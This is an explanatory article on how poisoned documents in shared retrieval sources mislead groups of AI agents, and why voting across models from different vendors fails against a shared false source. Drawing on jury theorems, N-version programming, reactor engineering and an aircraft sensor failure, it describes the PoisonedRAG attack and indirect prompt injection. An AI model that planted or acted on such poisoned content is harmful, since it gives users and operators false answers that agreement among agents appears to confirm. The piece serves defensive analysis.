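# Poisoned shared information sources and the limits of model diversity in groups of AI agents

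## Agents, retrieval and shared sources

Many AI systems now search for information before they answer. A bank's assistant may search the bank's manuals, while another assistant may search the open web. When several systems read the same material, one false document can mislead all of them, and their agreement makes the false answer look confirmed. Security researchers call the planting of such documents knowledge corruption or knowledge base poisoning. Reactor engineers use an older and broader term, common-mode failure, for a single cause that defeats several safeguards together.

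### Agents and groups of agents

An agent, as the term is used here, is a program that runs a language model in a loop. According to the taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), the software prompts the model, processes the output (for instance by calling a function the model has selected), and puts the result into the next prompt. The function may be a web search, a database lookup or a code interpreter, and some agents also keep a memory of earlier work. Whatever a tool returns becomes part of the text the model uses to produce its next step.

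An agent's base model is the trained language model it runs on, such as Claude or a Llama model, in the form its company releases. (Machine-learning engineers also use "base model" to mean a model that has not yet been fine-tuned.) Two agents can have different tools, prompts and memory and still run on the same base model.

An agent collective is a set of agents whose answers or actions someone combines or relies on together. The agents need not exchange messages. In the simplest arrangement, they vote, and the system takes the answer that most of them give. A more cautious approach is cross-checking, in which the operator compares the answers and holds back when they differ. In review, one agent proposes an answer or action, and others must approve it before it takes effect. Some systems require a fixed number of approvals, called a quorum.

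Model diversity, the practice of combining models from different companies, is a form of redundancy. Some aircraft carry three copies of a flight-control system so that two can outvote a third that has gone wrong. The third copy is useful only if the copies fail for different reasons, and two agents on the same base model share whatever weaknesses that model has. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on software that AI models write, defend and test, calls an ensemble of models from different vendors the most direct technical answer to correlated failure, though only a partial one.

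### How retrieval works

A language model's knowledge stops at the date of its training data, and models also produce fluent falsehoods. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is the standard remedy for both: the system fetches documents for a question and gives them to the model as context for its answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (2020), which trained a retriever and a text generator together. Nobody needs to train them together now. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, an early and influential attack on such systems, set out the plainer arrangement with a knowledge base, a retriever and a language model as separate parts. It works like this:

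1. The question becomes a search. A small model called an encoder turns the question Q into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near one another. An encoder does the same for every text T in the knowledge base.
2. The retriever gives each text a score, S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T)), where f_Q and f_T are the encoders for questions and texts and Sim is a measure of closeness such as the dot product. It returns the k texts with the highest scores. Zou and colleagues set k to 5 by default, over a knowledge base of 2,681,468 passages from Wikipedia.
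3. The system puts the question and the k texts into one prompt, and the model writes an answer from them.

An agent may search several times with different wordings, or use a commercial search engine instead of an embedding index, but the basic process is the same.

The score in step 2 measures how close a text is to the question, not whether the text is true. The model receives five of the nearly 2.7 million passages, so an attacker only needs to get a text into those five, without having to outweigh the whole knowledge base.

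### Three attacks that people confuse

An attacker can corrupt what a model learns, corrupt the sources it reads, or insert malicious instructions into its input. Writers use "poisoning" for the first two and sometimes for all three, which causes a lot of confusion.

Training-data poisoning happens before anyone queries the model. The attacker controls part of the data from which a model learns, for instance by buying expired web domains that a published training set still lists and putting new content on them. The damage is in the model's parameters. It affects only models trained on the bad data, and it can last until someone retrains them.

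An attacker can plant or alter a document so that agents who read it give the answer the attacker wants. This happens when the agents answer questions, and the model itself is unchanged. In one example from Zou and colleagues, the attacker wants the system to name Tim Cook when a user asks about OpenAI's chief executive. The planted passage reports, in the tone of a business article, that Cook left Apple in 2024 to lead OpenAI. They list malicious edits to Wikipedia, fake news and malicious sites on the open web, and an insider with access to a company's private database as ways to plant such passages. The document can affect any model that reads it, whichever company made the model, until the operator deletes it. Deletion ends the attack except where an agent has already copied the claim into its memory.

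Prompt injection puts instructions where the system expects content. For example, the attacker's text could tell the model to output "Tim Cook" whenever someone asks who runs OpenAI. NIST explains that this can work because language models receive data and instructions through one channel, with no reliable marker between them. The attack is usually called indirect prompt injection when a third party hides the instruction in a web page or file that the agent will read.

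Poisoned documents and indirect prompt injection both require the attacker to control something the model reads, so NIST classifies knowledge base poisoning as indirect prompt injection, with PoisonedRAG as the example. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) also combines the two. It describes an attacker who poisons a public page or a shared database entry, which an agent then retrieves and trusts, allowing the planted text to exploit the agent's tendency to follow instructions. Google DeepMind researchers put hidden instructions in web content and poisoned documents in RAG knowledge bases in separate classes, with a further class for falsified data aimed at networks of agents, according to The Decoder's summary, *Google DeepMind study exposes six traps*.

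Treating false claims and injected commands separately is more useful when the subject is defence. NIST's listed measures against indirect injection include filtering instructions out of third-party data and telling the model to disregard any that remain. An agent that did this perfectly would still read that Tim Cook runs OpenAI, because that passage contains no instruction. Zou and colleagues also noted that injected commands are less stealthy than false claims, since earlier work could detect them with few errors. A model that repeats a poisoned document is also doing what the designer of a RAG system asked it to do, which is to answer from the documents supplied. An attacker can put a false claim and a hidden command on the same page, but the results of an experiment on one may not apply to the other.

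### Measuring an attack, and naming the failure

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of targeted questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. Zou and colleagues drew 100 questions with definite answers from each of three datasets, had GPT-4 make up a wrong answer to each, and planted their texts. They reported success rates of around 90% and above for most models.

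The researchers counted an attack as successful if the attacker's answer appeared anywhere in the model's reply, so both "Tim Cook" and "The CEO of OpenAI is Tim Cook" would count. This method could also count replies that mention the false answer only to reject it. When they checked replies by hand, the success rate was within eight percentage points of the automatic one for every model and attack they compared, and the automatic rate was usually higher.

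A more serious limitation is that the attack success rate doesn't count cases where an attack spoils a correct answer without producing the one the attacker wanted. *A Failure-Mode Benchmark for Polymorphic Sybil Poisoning in RAG* (2026) argues that earlier studies missed these cases by reporting only that rate. In a group of agents, one that drifts to a third answer adds no vote for either the attacker's answer or the correct one. The success rate for a single agent can also differ widely from the rate for the group's combined answer, so it matters which one a paper reports.

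The engineering term for what happens to the group is "common-mode failure". Preckshot's *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (1994), a manual for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, defines such failures as "causally related failures of redundant or separate equipment". Designers of older analog systems could usually assume that these failures came from slow processes like corrosion, but that assumption doesn't hold for software. The parts that fail need not be defective themselves. All of a reactor's layers of protection depend on sensors, and Preckshot considers it a serious concern that one common sensor failure might disable more than one layer. A shared knowledge base poses the same risk to the agents that depend on it.

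The analogy with sensors is imperfect, and the difference makes things worse for the agents. Sensors fail by accident, at a rate engineers can try to estimate, whereas an attacker deliberately targets the source that all the agents depend on.

### Five agents and one knowledge base

Suppose a maintenance firm needs the highest safe operating temperature of an industrial pump, which is 80 °C. The firm asks five agents, each running on a base model from a different company, and takes the majority answer. All five search one knowledge base, which holds the manufacturer's manuals, service notes and pages copied from the web. Someone has added a false service bulletin in which the manufacturer raises the limit to 120 °C. The bulletin names the pump and uses similar wording to the question, so it ranks near the top of all five searches.

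The agents are independent in several respects. Five companies trained the models, using different mixtures of data and different methods, and the agents run separately without seeing each other's answers. If each could err only in its own way, their errors would scatter. One might misread a table and report 90, and another might confuse two pumps and report 60, but five separate mistakes would almost never all land on 120. An operator who sees "120 °C" five times would therefore have excellent evidence if the answers had separate origins, but all five agents took the figure from the same bulletin.

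Nobody has broken into any of these agents, and none of them is obeying a hidden command. Some of the five may not follow the false bulletin, because the genuine manual may be among the five documents each agent retrieves, and some models may give it more weight. Experiments are needed to find out how many agents follow the bulletin, and the reliability of the vote is then a question of probability.

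People build systems similar to this example. *TriShieldRAG* (2026) describes a layered defence for RAG whose last layer is a vote among Claude, Mistral Small and a small Llama model. Its designers picked these models because they were trained independently, not for their capability, but found that their errors were not independent when all three read the same retrieved text.

The models themselves are only partly independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same earlier models. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than chance. *The Honest Quorum Problem* (2026), about groups of AI validators that approve actions, concludes that one should measure how much of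 the vote can end up on the same wrong answer at once, rather than count providers.

So a collective might need different models, different evidence, or both. Using different evidence is called input diversity, which means that the agents read from sources that do not depend on one another. A second base model helps with an error inside the first one, while a second source helps with an error in the first source. Adding a model from another company can take an afternoon, but finding a second source on pump temperatures that did not copy the first may be hard, and for some questions no such source exists.

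Two 2026 papers vary the models and the information sources separately. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* reports a simulation in which changing only the model labels gave almost no protection against a fault in shared evidence, while separating the evidence paths gave a great deal. The programmers built the shared fault into the simulation, so it illustrates the mechanism more than it measures anything. *Engineering Reliable Commit Gates for Agentic AI* includes tests with actual language models, in which two checks both had to approve a proposed action. Using a different model for the second check lowered the approval rate for unsafe actions by about 11 percentage points, and using an independent source lowered it by about 41. The faults in these tests include stale and degraded data, which can arise by accident, whereas an attacker who learns that the agents read two sources can try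 to poison both.

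## Why a majority vote fails when the voters share evidence

The usual argument for asking five agents instead of one goes back to a theorem about majority decisions that the French mathematician Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers* (Sasahara, Naito and Fujie, 2026) traces several current practices to the same reasoning, including sampling one model many times and keeping the most frequent answer, and having a panel of models grade a piece of work.

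### Condorcet's theorem

The theorem concerns a question with two possible answers, one of them right. There are n voters, with n odd so that the vote cannot tie, and each is right with the same probability p. It rests on two assumptions:

- Competence: p is greater than one half.
- Independence: learning that one voter is right or wrong gives no information about whether another is.

Under these assumptions, the probability that most of the voters are right rises as n grows and approaches 1. For a given n it is

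M(n, p) = Σ C(n, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(n − k), summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where k is the number of voters who are right and C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing them. Take five voters who are each right 90% of the time. Exactly three are right with probability 0.073, exactly four with 0.328 and all five with 0.590, so M(5, 0.9) is about 0.991. One voter in this group errs one time in ten, while the majority errs less than one time in a hundred.

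The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a short proof that the probability of a correct majority approaches 1 as the group grows. The votes behave like repeated tosses of one coin biased towards the truth. By the law of large numbers, the share of correct votes approaches p, the chance that each vote is correct. Since p is above one half, the majority in a large enough group is almost certain to be correct.

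The same reasoning works in reverse for voters who are usually wrong. *Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026), a theoretical paper on combining unreliable problem-solvers, gives bounds for both cases. If p is above one half, the majority is right with probability at least 1 − exp(−2n(p − ½)²). If p is below one half, it is right with probability at most exp(−2n(½ − p)²), which shrinks towards zero as voters join. For example, a large group of voters who are each right 40% of the time is almost always wrong.

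It is easy to accept that good models are competent on ordinary questions, but harder to judge whether their votes are independent. Five agents that never exchange a message are causally independent, since no agent's answer influences another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a tempting mistake to conclude that their votes are also statistically independent. Anything that influences two voters at once creates a correlation between their votes. The entry's examples include shared evidence, concepts and methods, as well as conditions unrelated to the question, such as noise or heat.

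### Jurors who have the same evidence

*A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* (Dietrich and List, 2004) analyzes what happens when the common cause is the evidence itself. Its argument depends on the difference between two causal diagrams. In the diagram for Condorcet's model, an arrow runs from the state of the world (guilty or not guilty) directly to each vote. In Dietrich and List's diagram, one arrow runs from the state of the world to the body of evidence, and an arrow runs from the evidence to each vote. In the earlier pump example, which fits the second diagram, the state of the world is the true limit of 80 °C, the evidence is the knowledge base, and the votes are the five agents' answers.

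Condorcet's diagram would fit a jury in which every juror, including any added later, had found a separate, independent clue at the crime scene. Real jurors hear the same witnesses in the same courtroom, and most legal systems forbid them to use any other evidence.

When voters share evidence, one voter's mistake helps predict another's. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and learns that the first ten jurors have voted "not guilty". The observer will infer that the evidence is highly misleading and expect the eleventh juror to make the same mistake. If Condorcet's independence assumption held, the ten votes would not help predict the eleventh. Similarly, someone who knows that the pump's limit is 80 °C and sees four agents answer 120 °C should expect 120 °C from the fifth.

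The votes are independent once the evidence is held fixed. One juror may take a defendant's smile as a sign of innocence and another as a sign of guilt, but such differences are specific to each juror.

Dietrich and List therefore redefine a juror's competence as the probability p_e that the juror's vote matches f(e), the ideal interpretation of the evidence e. The ideal interpretation is the verdict of someone who reads the evidence as well as possible without knowing the truth. Competence must be above one half for every body of evidence, but it might be 0.95 when the evidence is plain and 0.55 when it is confusing. Evidence is misleading when even the ideal interpretation is wrong, for example when the wind has blown an innocent person's hair to the crime scene.

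Their theorem is that, as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the evidence is not misleading. The proof goes as follows:

1. Hold the evidence fixed at e. The votes are now independent, and each matches f(e) with probability p_e, which is above one half.
2. By the law of large numbers, the share of votes that match f(e) approaches p_e. The probability that most votes match f(e) therefore approaches 1. This is Condorcet's argument with the ideal interpretation in place of the truth.
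3. Since step 2 holds for every possible e, it also holds on average over all of them. (Taking the limit inside the average needs a justification, which the dominated convergence theorem supplies.) A very large jury therefore almost always returns the ideal interpretation.
4. The ideal interpretation is true exactly when the evidence is not misleading, so the probability of a true majority verdict approaches the probability of that event.

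Adding jurors averages out the noise in how they read the evidence, but not the noise in the evidence itself. In earlier models where jurors copy an opinion leader or belong to the same school of thought, the probability of a correct majority still approached 1 as long as the votes were not too highly correlated, though usually more slowly than with independent votes. In Dietrich and List's model, the limit is below 1.

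The result still holds if jurors notice different details or miss part of the evidence, as long as whatever they use comes from e. This matters for agents whose searches return different passages from one knowledge base, because the knowledge base still limits what they can learn as a group.

Dietrich and List assume that jurors interpret every body of evidence better than chance, which does not fit poisoned documents well. Suppose a knowledge base holds both the false service bulletin and the genuine pump manual. An ideal reader might notice the conflict, check where the bulletin came from and reject it, in which case the evidence is not misleading by their definition. Most language models might follow the bulletin anyway. The limit on a group's accuracy depends on how its agents actually read the evidence, and an estimate based on an ideal reader may be too high.

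### Holding every common cause fixed

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, give a version that does not need the ideal reader. They conclude that holding the true state of the world fixed is not enough to make opinions independent. For example, if sunshine makes jurors lenient, one juror's vote for "innocent" is evidence that the sun is shining, and therefore that the next juror will vote the same way, even when the observer already knows that the defendant is innocent.

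Their remedy is to hold fixed the truth and all the common causes of the opinions, whether or not those causes count as evidence. They call this combination the "problem". The truth has to be included separately because it does not always cause the opinions. For example, a defendant's purchase of cyanide may lead both to a murder and to the jurors' suspicions, without the murder influencing the jurors.

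They then measure competence on each problem by the voters' own accuracy. In their simplest theorem, a voter is right with probability p on an easy problem and 1 − p on a hard one, with p above one half. As the group grows, the probability of a correct majority converges to the probability that the problem is easy. In one of their hard problems, a team of doctors must decide whether a woman is pregnant after her test has given a rare false negative. Even if every doctor is excellent, adding more doctors who read the same test result will not help.

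Holding more facts fixed can make agents' errors independent but also make the agents less reliable on some questions, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the fundamental tension between independence and competence. Averaged over all questions, good agents are right more often than not, but their errors are correlated. Separating the questions by whether the source is poisoned may make the errors independent within each group, but the agents may then be wrong more often than right on the poisoned ones. Condorcet's theorem requires both independence and competence, and they rarely hold together when agents share a source that can mislead them.

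### A formula for one shared source

Suppose an odd number n of agents read one shared source. With probability q, the source is poisoned on the question asked, and each agent then gives the attacker's answer with probability s, its susceptibility. Otherwise the evidence is sound, and each agent is right with probability p, its clean accuracy. For now, assume the question has only two possible answers, so an agent that rejects the attacker's answer gives the right one.

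Within each of the two cases, the agents' errors are independent, so Condorcet's sum applies. The majority is right with probability M(n, p) when the source is sound and M(n, 1 − s) when it is poisoned. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur gives

P(correct) = (1 − q) · M(n, p) + q · M(n, 1 − s).

*Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (Krishnamaneni and Kurni, 2026) uses the same two-state model, written in terms of error rates.

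As an invented example, let p = 0.9, s = 0.8 and q = 0.05. The results below are original calculations from the formula, not findings from cited work. One agent is right with probability 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865. For five agents, M(5, 0.9) = 0.9914 and M(5, 0.2) = 0.0579, so the majority is right with probability 0.95 × 0.9914 + 0.05 × 0.0579 = 0.945. As the number of agents grows without limit, the two M values approach 1 and 0, and the probability that the majority is right approaches 0.95.

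| Agents voting | Wrong on sound evidence | Wrong on poisoned evidence | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.865 |
| 5 | 0.008 | 0.047 | 0.945 |
| 9 | 0.001 | 0.049 | 0.950 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 0.050 | 0.950 |

The vote is worth having, since it cuts total errors by more than half. But it reduces only ordinary mistakes, and errors from the poisoned source become slightly more common. On poisoned questions, the attacker succeeds 80% of the time against one agent and 94% of the time against a majority vote of five, because the other agents outvote the occasional one that reads the evidence correctly.

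An operator could easily overestimate the group's accuracy. Suppose the operator measures each agent's overall accuracy as 0.865 and applies Condorcet's theorem as if the agents were independent. The predicted accuracy for a majority vote of five agents is M(5, 0.865) = 0.980. The true accuracy is 0.945, so the group fails almost three times as often as the operator expects.

The value q is an average over questions, but an attacker doesn't choose questions at random. On a question that the attacker has successfully targeted, q is 1, and the probability of a right answer falls from 0.2 with one agent to 0.058 with five. A firm that asks a thousand harmless questions for every poisoned one will see high accuracy overall, even if its agents get the poisoned question wrong and that question is the one about the pump.

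Adding agents can reduce even overall accuracy. With the numbers above, accuracy peaks at about 0.9503 with eleven agents and then falls back towards 0.95. This drop is trivial, but it is larger when agents are only slightly more likely than not to follow the poisoned source. With s = 0.55, nine agents are right with probability 0.968, but accuracy still approaches 0.95 as the group grows. Dietrich and Spiekermann warned that a larger group can be less accurate even when most problems are easy, if accuracy on easy problems and accuracy on hard ones are not equally far from one half.

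Krishnamaneni and Kurni give figures for a harsher case. Nine agents each err 20% of the time under ordinary conditions, but a shared failure occurs in 10% of cases and raises each agent's error rate to 80%. Overall, a single agent is wrong in 26% of cases and the majority in 11.57%. Without shared failures, the majority would be wrong in only 1.96%.

Changing how the agents share their votes does not help. The error stays at 11.57% when each agent sends its vote to every other, and rises to 12.42% when three group leaders each report only their group's majority. Adding a checker may not help either. If the checker normally errs 2% of the time but always errs during a shared failure, letting it decide every case gives an error of 11.80%, slightly worse than the unchecked vote. All these figures were calculated exactly from made-up votes, without language models, so they follow from the assumptions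 and do not measure how often real agents fail.

### When most agents resist

The formula gives a very different result if s is below one half. If each agent follows the poisoned document only 40% of the time, five agents produce a correct majority on a poisoned question with probability M(5, 0.6) = 0.683, compared with 0.6 for a single agent. With 25 agents the probability is about 0.85, and it approaches 1 as the group grows. With p and q as before, overall accuracy is 0.976 for five agents and also approaches 1.

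Model diversity can therefore help against a shared poisoned source when most of the models resist the poison independently, but not when most of them follow it. If s is exactly one half, the votes on a poisoned question amount to coin tosses, and the limit is 1 − q/2, or 0.975 in the example. Whether s is above or below one half for real models is an empirical question, and the answer can vary with the model and the document.

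The threshold of one half holds only when there are two possible answers. Many questions have more, and an agent confused by a false document may give an answer that is neither the attacker's nor the correct one. Suppose 45% of agents give the attacker's answer to a poisoned question, 35% give the correct one, and the other 20% make various mistakes. Susceptibility is below one half, yet a system that takes the most common answer will return the attacker's. In a large group, a system that requires more than half the votes will usually return nothing, which may be the better outcome. Aksu's condition for voting to work with several answers is that the correct one must be expected to get more votes than each alternative.

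Researchers often describe the problem in terms of correlation, which is informative but can mislead. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) gives the variance of the share of correct votes among N agents as p(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)c)/N, where p is each agent's overall accuracy and c is the average correlation between two agents' correctness. As N grows, the variance approaches zero if c = 0, but approaches p(1 − p)c if c is fixed and positive. The paper concludes that more agents alone do not guarantee more reliable majorities.

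In the worked example with s = 0.8, the correlation c is only about 0.20, but the majority in a very large group is wrong when the source is poisoned. The share of correct votes is 90% when the source is sound and 20% when it is poisoned, and the remaining variance comes from the gap between these shares. With s = 0.4, the shares are 90% and 60%. The correlation is still positive, at about 0.04, but the majority is right whether the source is sound or poisoned.

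Aksu proves that shared causes of error set a floor under the failure rate of a large group's vote exactly when they can push the agents' accuracy below one half. Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, reach a similar result for repeated samples from one base model. As samples accumulate, the vote's failure rate tends to the probability that the samples' shared error rate is above one half, plus half the probability that it is exactly one half.

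### Models that differ, and models that fail together

The analysis so far assumes that all agents are equally susceptible, but agents on different base models probably are not. Dietrich and List note that their result still holds when jurors differ in competence, as long as average competence stays above one half in the limit. In a small group, the spread around the average also matters.

*More, better or different?* (2024), a paper on jury theorems, gives an example based on a 1956 theorem of Wassily Hoeffding. By the formula above, three jurors who are each right with probability 0.7 return a wrong verdict about 22% of the time. Three jurors with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.1 have the same average, but their majority is always right because the two perfect jurors outvote the poor one.

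This is encouraging only if the average is above one half. Suppose five models resist a poisoned document with an average probability of 0.2. If each resists independently with probability 0.2, the majority is right 5.8% of the time. If one model always resists and the other four never do, the average is the same but the majority is never right. The model that resists can't change the result of the vote, although an operator who knew which model it was could ask it alone.

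The majority's accuracy therefore depends heavily on the number of robust models. Suppose that robust models follow the poison with probability 0.2 and the others with probability 0.9. With two robust models out of five, the majority is right on a poisoned question 18% of the time. Replacing one of the other models with a robust one raises this to 59%. But one robust model on its own would be right 80% of the time, better than either group.

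These calculations assume that each model resists or fails independently once the document is poisoned. That is doubtful, because forgeries vary in quality. Some may be so clumsy that nearly every model rejects them, and others so convincing that nearly every model accepts them. Suppose half of the poisoned documents have s = 0.7 and the other half s = 0.1. The average is 0.4, as in the earlier example, but a majority vote of five agents is now right on 58% of poisoned questions instead of 68%. As the group grows, the figure falls toward 50% instead of rising toward 100%, because most agents accept the more convincing half of the forgeries. In the extreme case, all the models resist the same 60% of documents and follow the other 40%, and a vote is no more accurate than a single agent, however large the group.

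The average susceptibility can also make a majority vote look worse than it is. If a quarter of the documents have s = 0.35 and the rest have s = 0.95, the average is 0.8, but the majority in a large group will be right about that quarter. With five agents, the chance of a correct majority on a poisoned question is 19%, compared with 5.8% if every document had s = 0.8.

In Dietrich and Spiekermann's terms, the quality of the forgery is another common cause, and leaving it out of the calculation makes the agents seem more independent than they are. Predicting how a group will do requires each model's results on the same documents, question by question, not just its average susceptibility.

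### Two kinds of common cause

A shared base model is also a common cause of error, even when each agent reads sound evidence from a separate source. The formula covers this case if q is the probability that a question hits one of the model's blind spots and s is the probability that an agent on that model errs there. Anchan and Sen give a simple example in which the failure rate of a vote cannot fall below the error rate of one sample multiplied by the correlation between samples. If each sample errs 10% of the time and the correlation is 0.3, the vote fails at least 3% of the time, however many samples it includes.

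The table shows which common cause each combination of models and inputs removes, assuming that the agents vote and do not influence one another.

| | Same inputs | Different inputs |
|---|---|---|
| **Same base model** | Removes neither common cause. The vote averages out only random variation between runs. | Removes dependence on a single poisoned source. The model's blind spots remain, including any weakness for a particular style of forgery. |
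| **Different base models** | Removes blind spots that belong to one model. The poisoned source remains, and in a large group it wins whenever most of the models follow it. | Removes both, to the extent that the models do not share training data and the sources do not copy one another or fall to the same attacker. |

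## What different designs protect against, in engineering and in language models

Using different designs protects only against particular kinds of failure. A hospital with two backup generators from different makers is protected against a manufacturing defect in one of them, but if both draw on the same tank, one bad delivery of fuel stops both. Similarly, a group of agents built on different base models has some protection against a flaw in one model, but a poisoned source that they all use can still mislead the whole group.

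### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

The closest precedent in software is N-version programming, which dates to 1978 according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026). Separate teams write N versions of a program from one specification, all N run on the same input, and the system uses the majority output. If three versions each fail independently on one input in a thousand, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

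The calculation assumes independence, which Knight and Leveson tested in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They gave students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, a specification for a simplified anti-missile program, which reads simulated radar echoes and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. The researchers accepted nine programs from Virginia and eighteen from Irvine, each after it had passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a trusted "gold" program.

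Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, whereas independent programs with the same failure rates would have done so on about 126. On two inputs, eight programs failed together. The difference between the observed and expected numbers was about 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

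About half the faults involved two or more programs. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis involved programs from both universities, so the coincidences did not come from classmates thinking alike. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer checked whether three points lie on a straight line by looking for an angle of zero and forgot to look for 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem are harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places. They also raise the possibility that testing catches the one-off mistakes and leaves the common ones.

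Knight and Leveson acknowledged that the programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, that most of the programmers had little professional experience, and that the experiment used only one problem. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the assumption of independence predicts. Some proponents of the method attacked the experiment, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, the two researchers accused them of inaccuracy. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the reliability life-critical software needs.

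Two details of the design matter for agents. First, the students could use any reference books they liked, because Knight and Leveson reasoned that separate companies might well consult the same books. Overlapping training data is a similar shared source for language models, since it affects how they are built, before anyone uses them. Second, the gold program read the same radar data as the 27 others, so a false radar echo could never have counted as an error. The experiment measured only faults inside the programs. Separate versions should guard against these faults, but the protection was weaker than claimed.

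### Designs and signals in a reactor

Reactor engineers have terms for these distinctions. Preckshot lists six kinds of diversity in the manual for the US nuclear regulator. The last column of the table below is an analogy with agents and is not from the manual.

| Kind | In a reactor protection system | Closest match in a group of agents |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Different approaches to one problem, such as analog and digital circuits | Base models with different architectures |
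| Software | Programs that separate teams write for the same purpose | Base models that separate teams train |
| Equipment | Sufficiently unlike hardware for similar functions | Models from different companies, if neither derives from the other |
| Human | Different people to design, test or maintain the parts | Different people maintaining the models or the sources |
| Functional | Different physical actions with overlapping effects, such as inserting control rods and injecting boron | Different ways of checking an action, such as a calculation and a document search |
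| Signal | Different measured quantities, any of which can reveal the trouble | Sources that do not depend on one another |

Using different base models mostly provides design and software diversity, while using different information sources provides signal diversity. Preckshot is lukewarm about software diversity and cites Knight and Leveson, though he calls the data "very sparse". He also warns that buying from different manufacturers does not guarantee different equipment, since two suppliers may relabel and sell the same circuit board.

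The manual treats wrong sensor readings as a separate type of failure. For example, an accident may change how an instrument responds, so that the sensors designers counted on give misleading values. Nobody can predict such failures in detail, and Preckshot prescribes signal diversity, meaning another way to detect the event, rather than better or more varied computers. He tells analysts to assume that equipment downstream of a failure works perfectly and responds exactly to the signals it receives, right or wrong. A language model that answers faithfully from a false document behaves like that equipment.

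He also ranks the ways to get different signals. The best is to measure different quantities through different physical effects, such as pressure and neutron flux. The next best is to measure different quantities through the same effect, as when pressure and water level both depend on differential pressure sensors. The weakest of the three is to measure the same quantity with a second set of similar sensors. For the maintenance firm with the pump, a second knowledge base of the same kind of web pages would rank near the bottom, and the manufacturer's own test records would rank much higher.

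Diversity still does not replace separation. Preckshot assumes that diverse parts will fail simultaneously if they depend on one another, and calls diversity a "necessary accessory to independence". The title of the regulator's later review guidance, the NRC's *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), specifies that it covers diversity against common-cause failure "due to latent design defects".

### Restating the same input

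Some faults can be handled with less work than writing a second program. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes a paper by Knight and Paul Ammann on what they called data diversity, in which one program runs several times on inputs that differ in form but not in meaning.

Software often fails only on inputs in certain regions of the input space, some of them tiny, so slightly changing an input may avoid the failure. In a "retry block", the program checks its own output and, if the check fails, restates the input and tries again. In "N-copy programming", several copies of the program run on the same input restated in different ways, then vote on the output.

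Ammann and Knight tried retry blocks on seven faults from the launch programs, restating the input by moving each radar point a small distance in a random direction. Assuming that the check never errs, they found that a single retry eliminated four of the seven faults. For the other three, the result depended on the distance and the number of retries. With the largest distance and three retries, one fault's probability of causing a failure fell to 3% of its former value, while another's fell only to 75%.

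People do something similar with language models when they reword a question, shuffle the order of the documents or translate the text, and then combine the answers. This can help if the model handles a particular wording badly. It can't help with the false service bulletin, because a valid restatement, by Ammann and Knight's definition, preserves the information content of the data. Every version would still contain the false claim that the pump can run at 120 °C, even if the figure were converted to 248 °F. Rewording a search can do more, but only because it may return different documents and so change the evidence.

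### Two frozen sensors against one

On 5 November 2014 an Airbus A321 with 109 people aboard took off from Bilbao for Munich. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 171411* identifies it as Lufthansa flight LH1829. The aircraft had three angle-of-attack sensors, all with the same part number, which measured the angle at which the wing meets the air. If that angle becomes too large the wing stalls, so the flight control computers lower the nose when the sensors indicate that a stall is near.

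BFU's *Interim Report* (2015), from the German accident investigator, gives this sequence, based partly on the manufacturer's analysis:

1. About eight minutes after take-off, in air at −35 °C, sensors 1 and 2 froze at nearly the same angle, around 4.5 degrees.
2. The computers monitor all three sensors and reject any that strays too far from the mean. As long as they have not rejected sensor 1 or sensor 2, however, they calculate only with those two.
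3. The threshold for stall protection falls as an aircraft speeds up, and it had dropped to 4.2 degrees by the time the co-pilot disconnected the autopilot. The frozen readings were now above the threshold, and the computers pushed the nose down.
4. About a minute later, the computers rejected the third sensor's data because its value differed too much from the other two.

The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet before the commander stopped the descent by pulling his control stick all the way back. He then had to keep pulling to hold the aircraft level. The fault display listed sensor 3, and the crew briefly switched off the unit that processed its readings, but this changed nothing. Technicians on the ground looked at the readings from all three sensors and suggested that sensors 1 and 2 might be the frozen ones. When the crew switched off the second unit, this disabled the stall protection,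 and the aircraft flew normally again and landed safely.

The computers formally excluded the third sensor only after the dive had begun, though they had been ignoring it from the start. Two sensors agreed because they had failed in the same way, and the system discarded the one that differed. The agreement also misled the people involved, who first looked for the fault in the wrong place.

A similar failure preceded the 2008 crash of an XL Airways Germany A320 near Perpignan. According to the Flight Safety Foundation's summary of the official report, water entered sensors 1 and 2 when workers rinsed the aircraft three days earlier. The water froze at altitude, and both sensors stopped moving.

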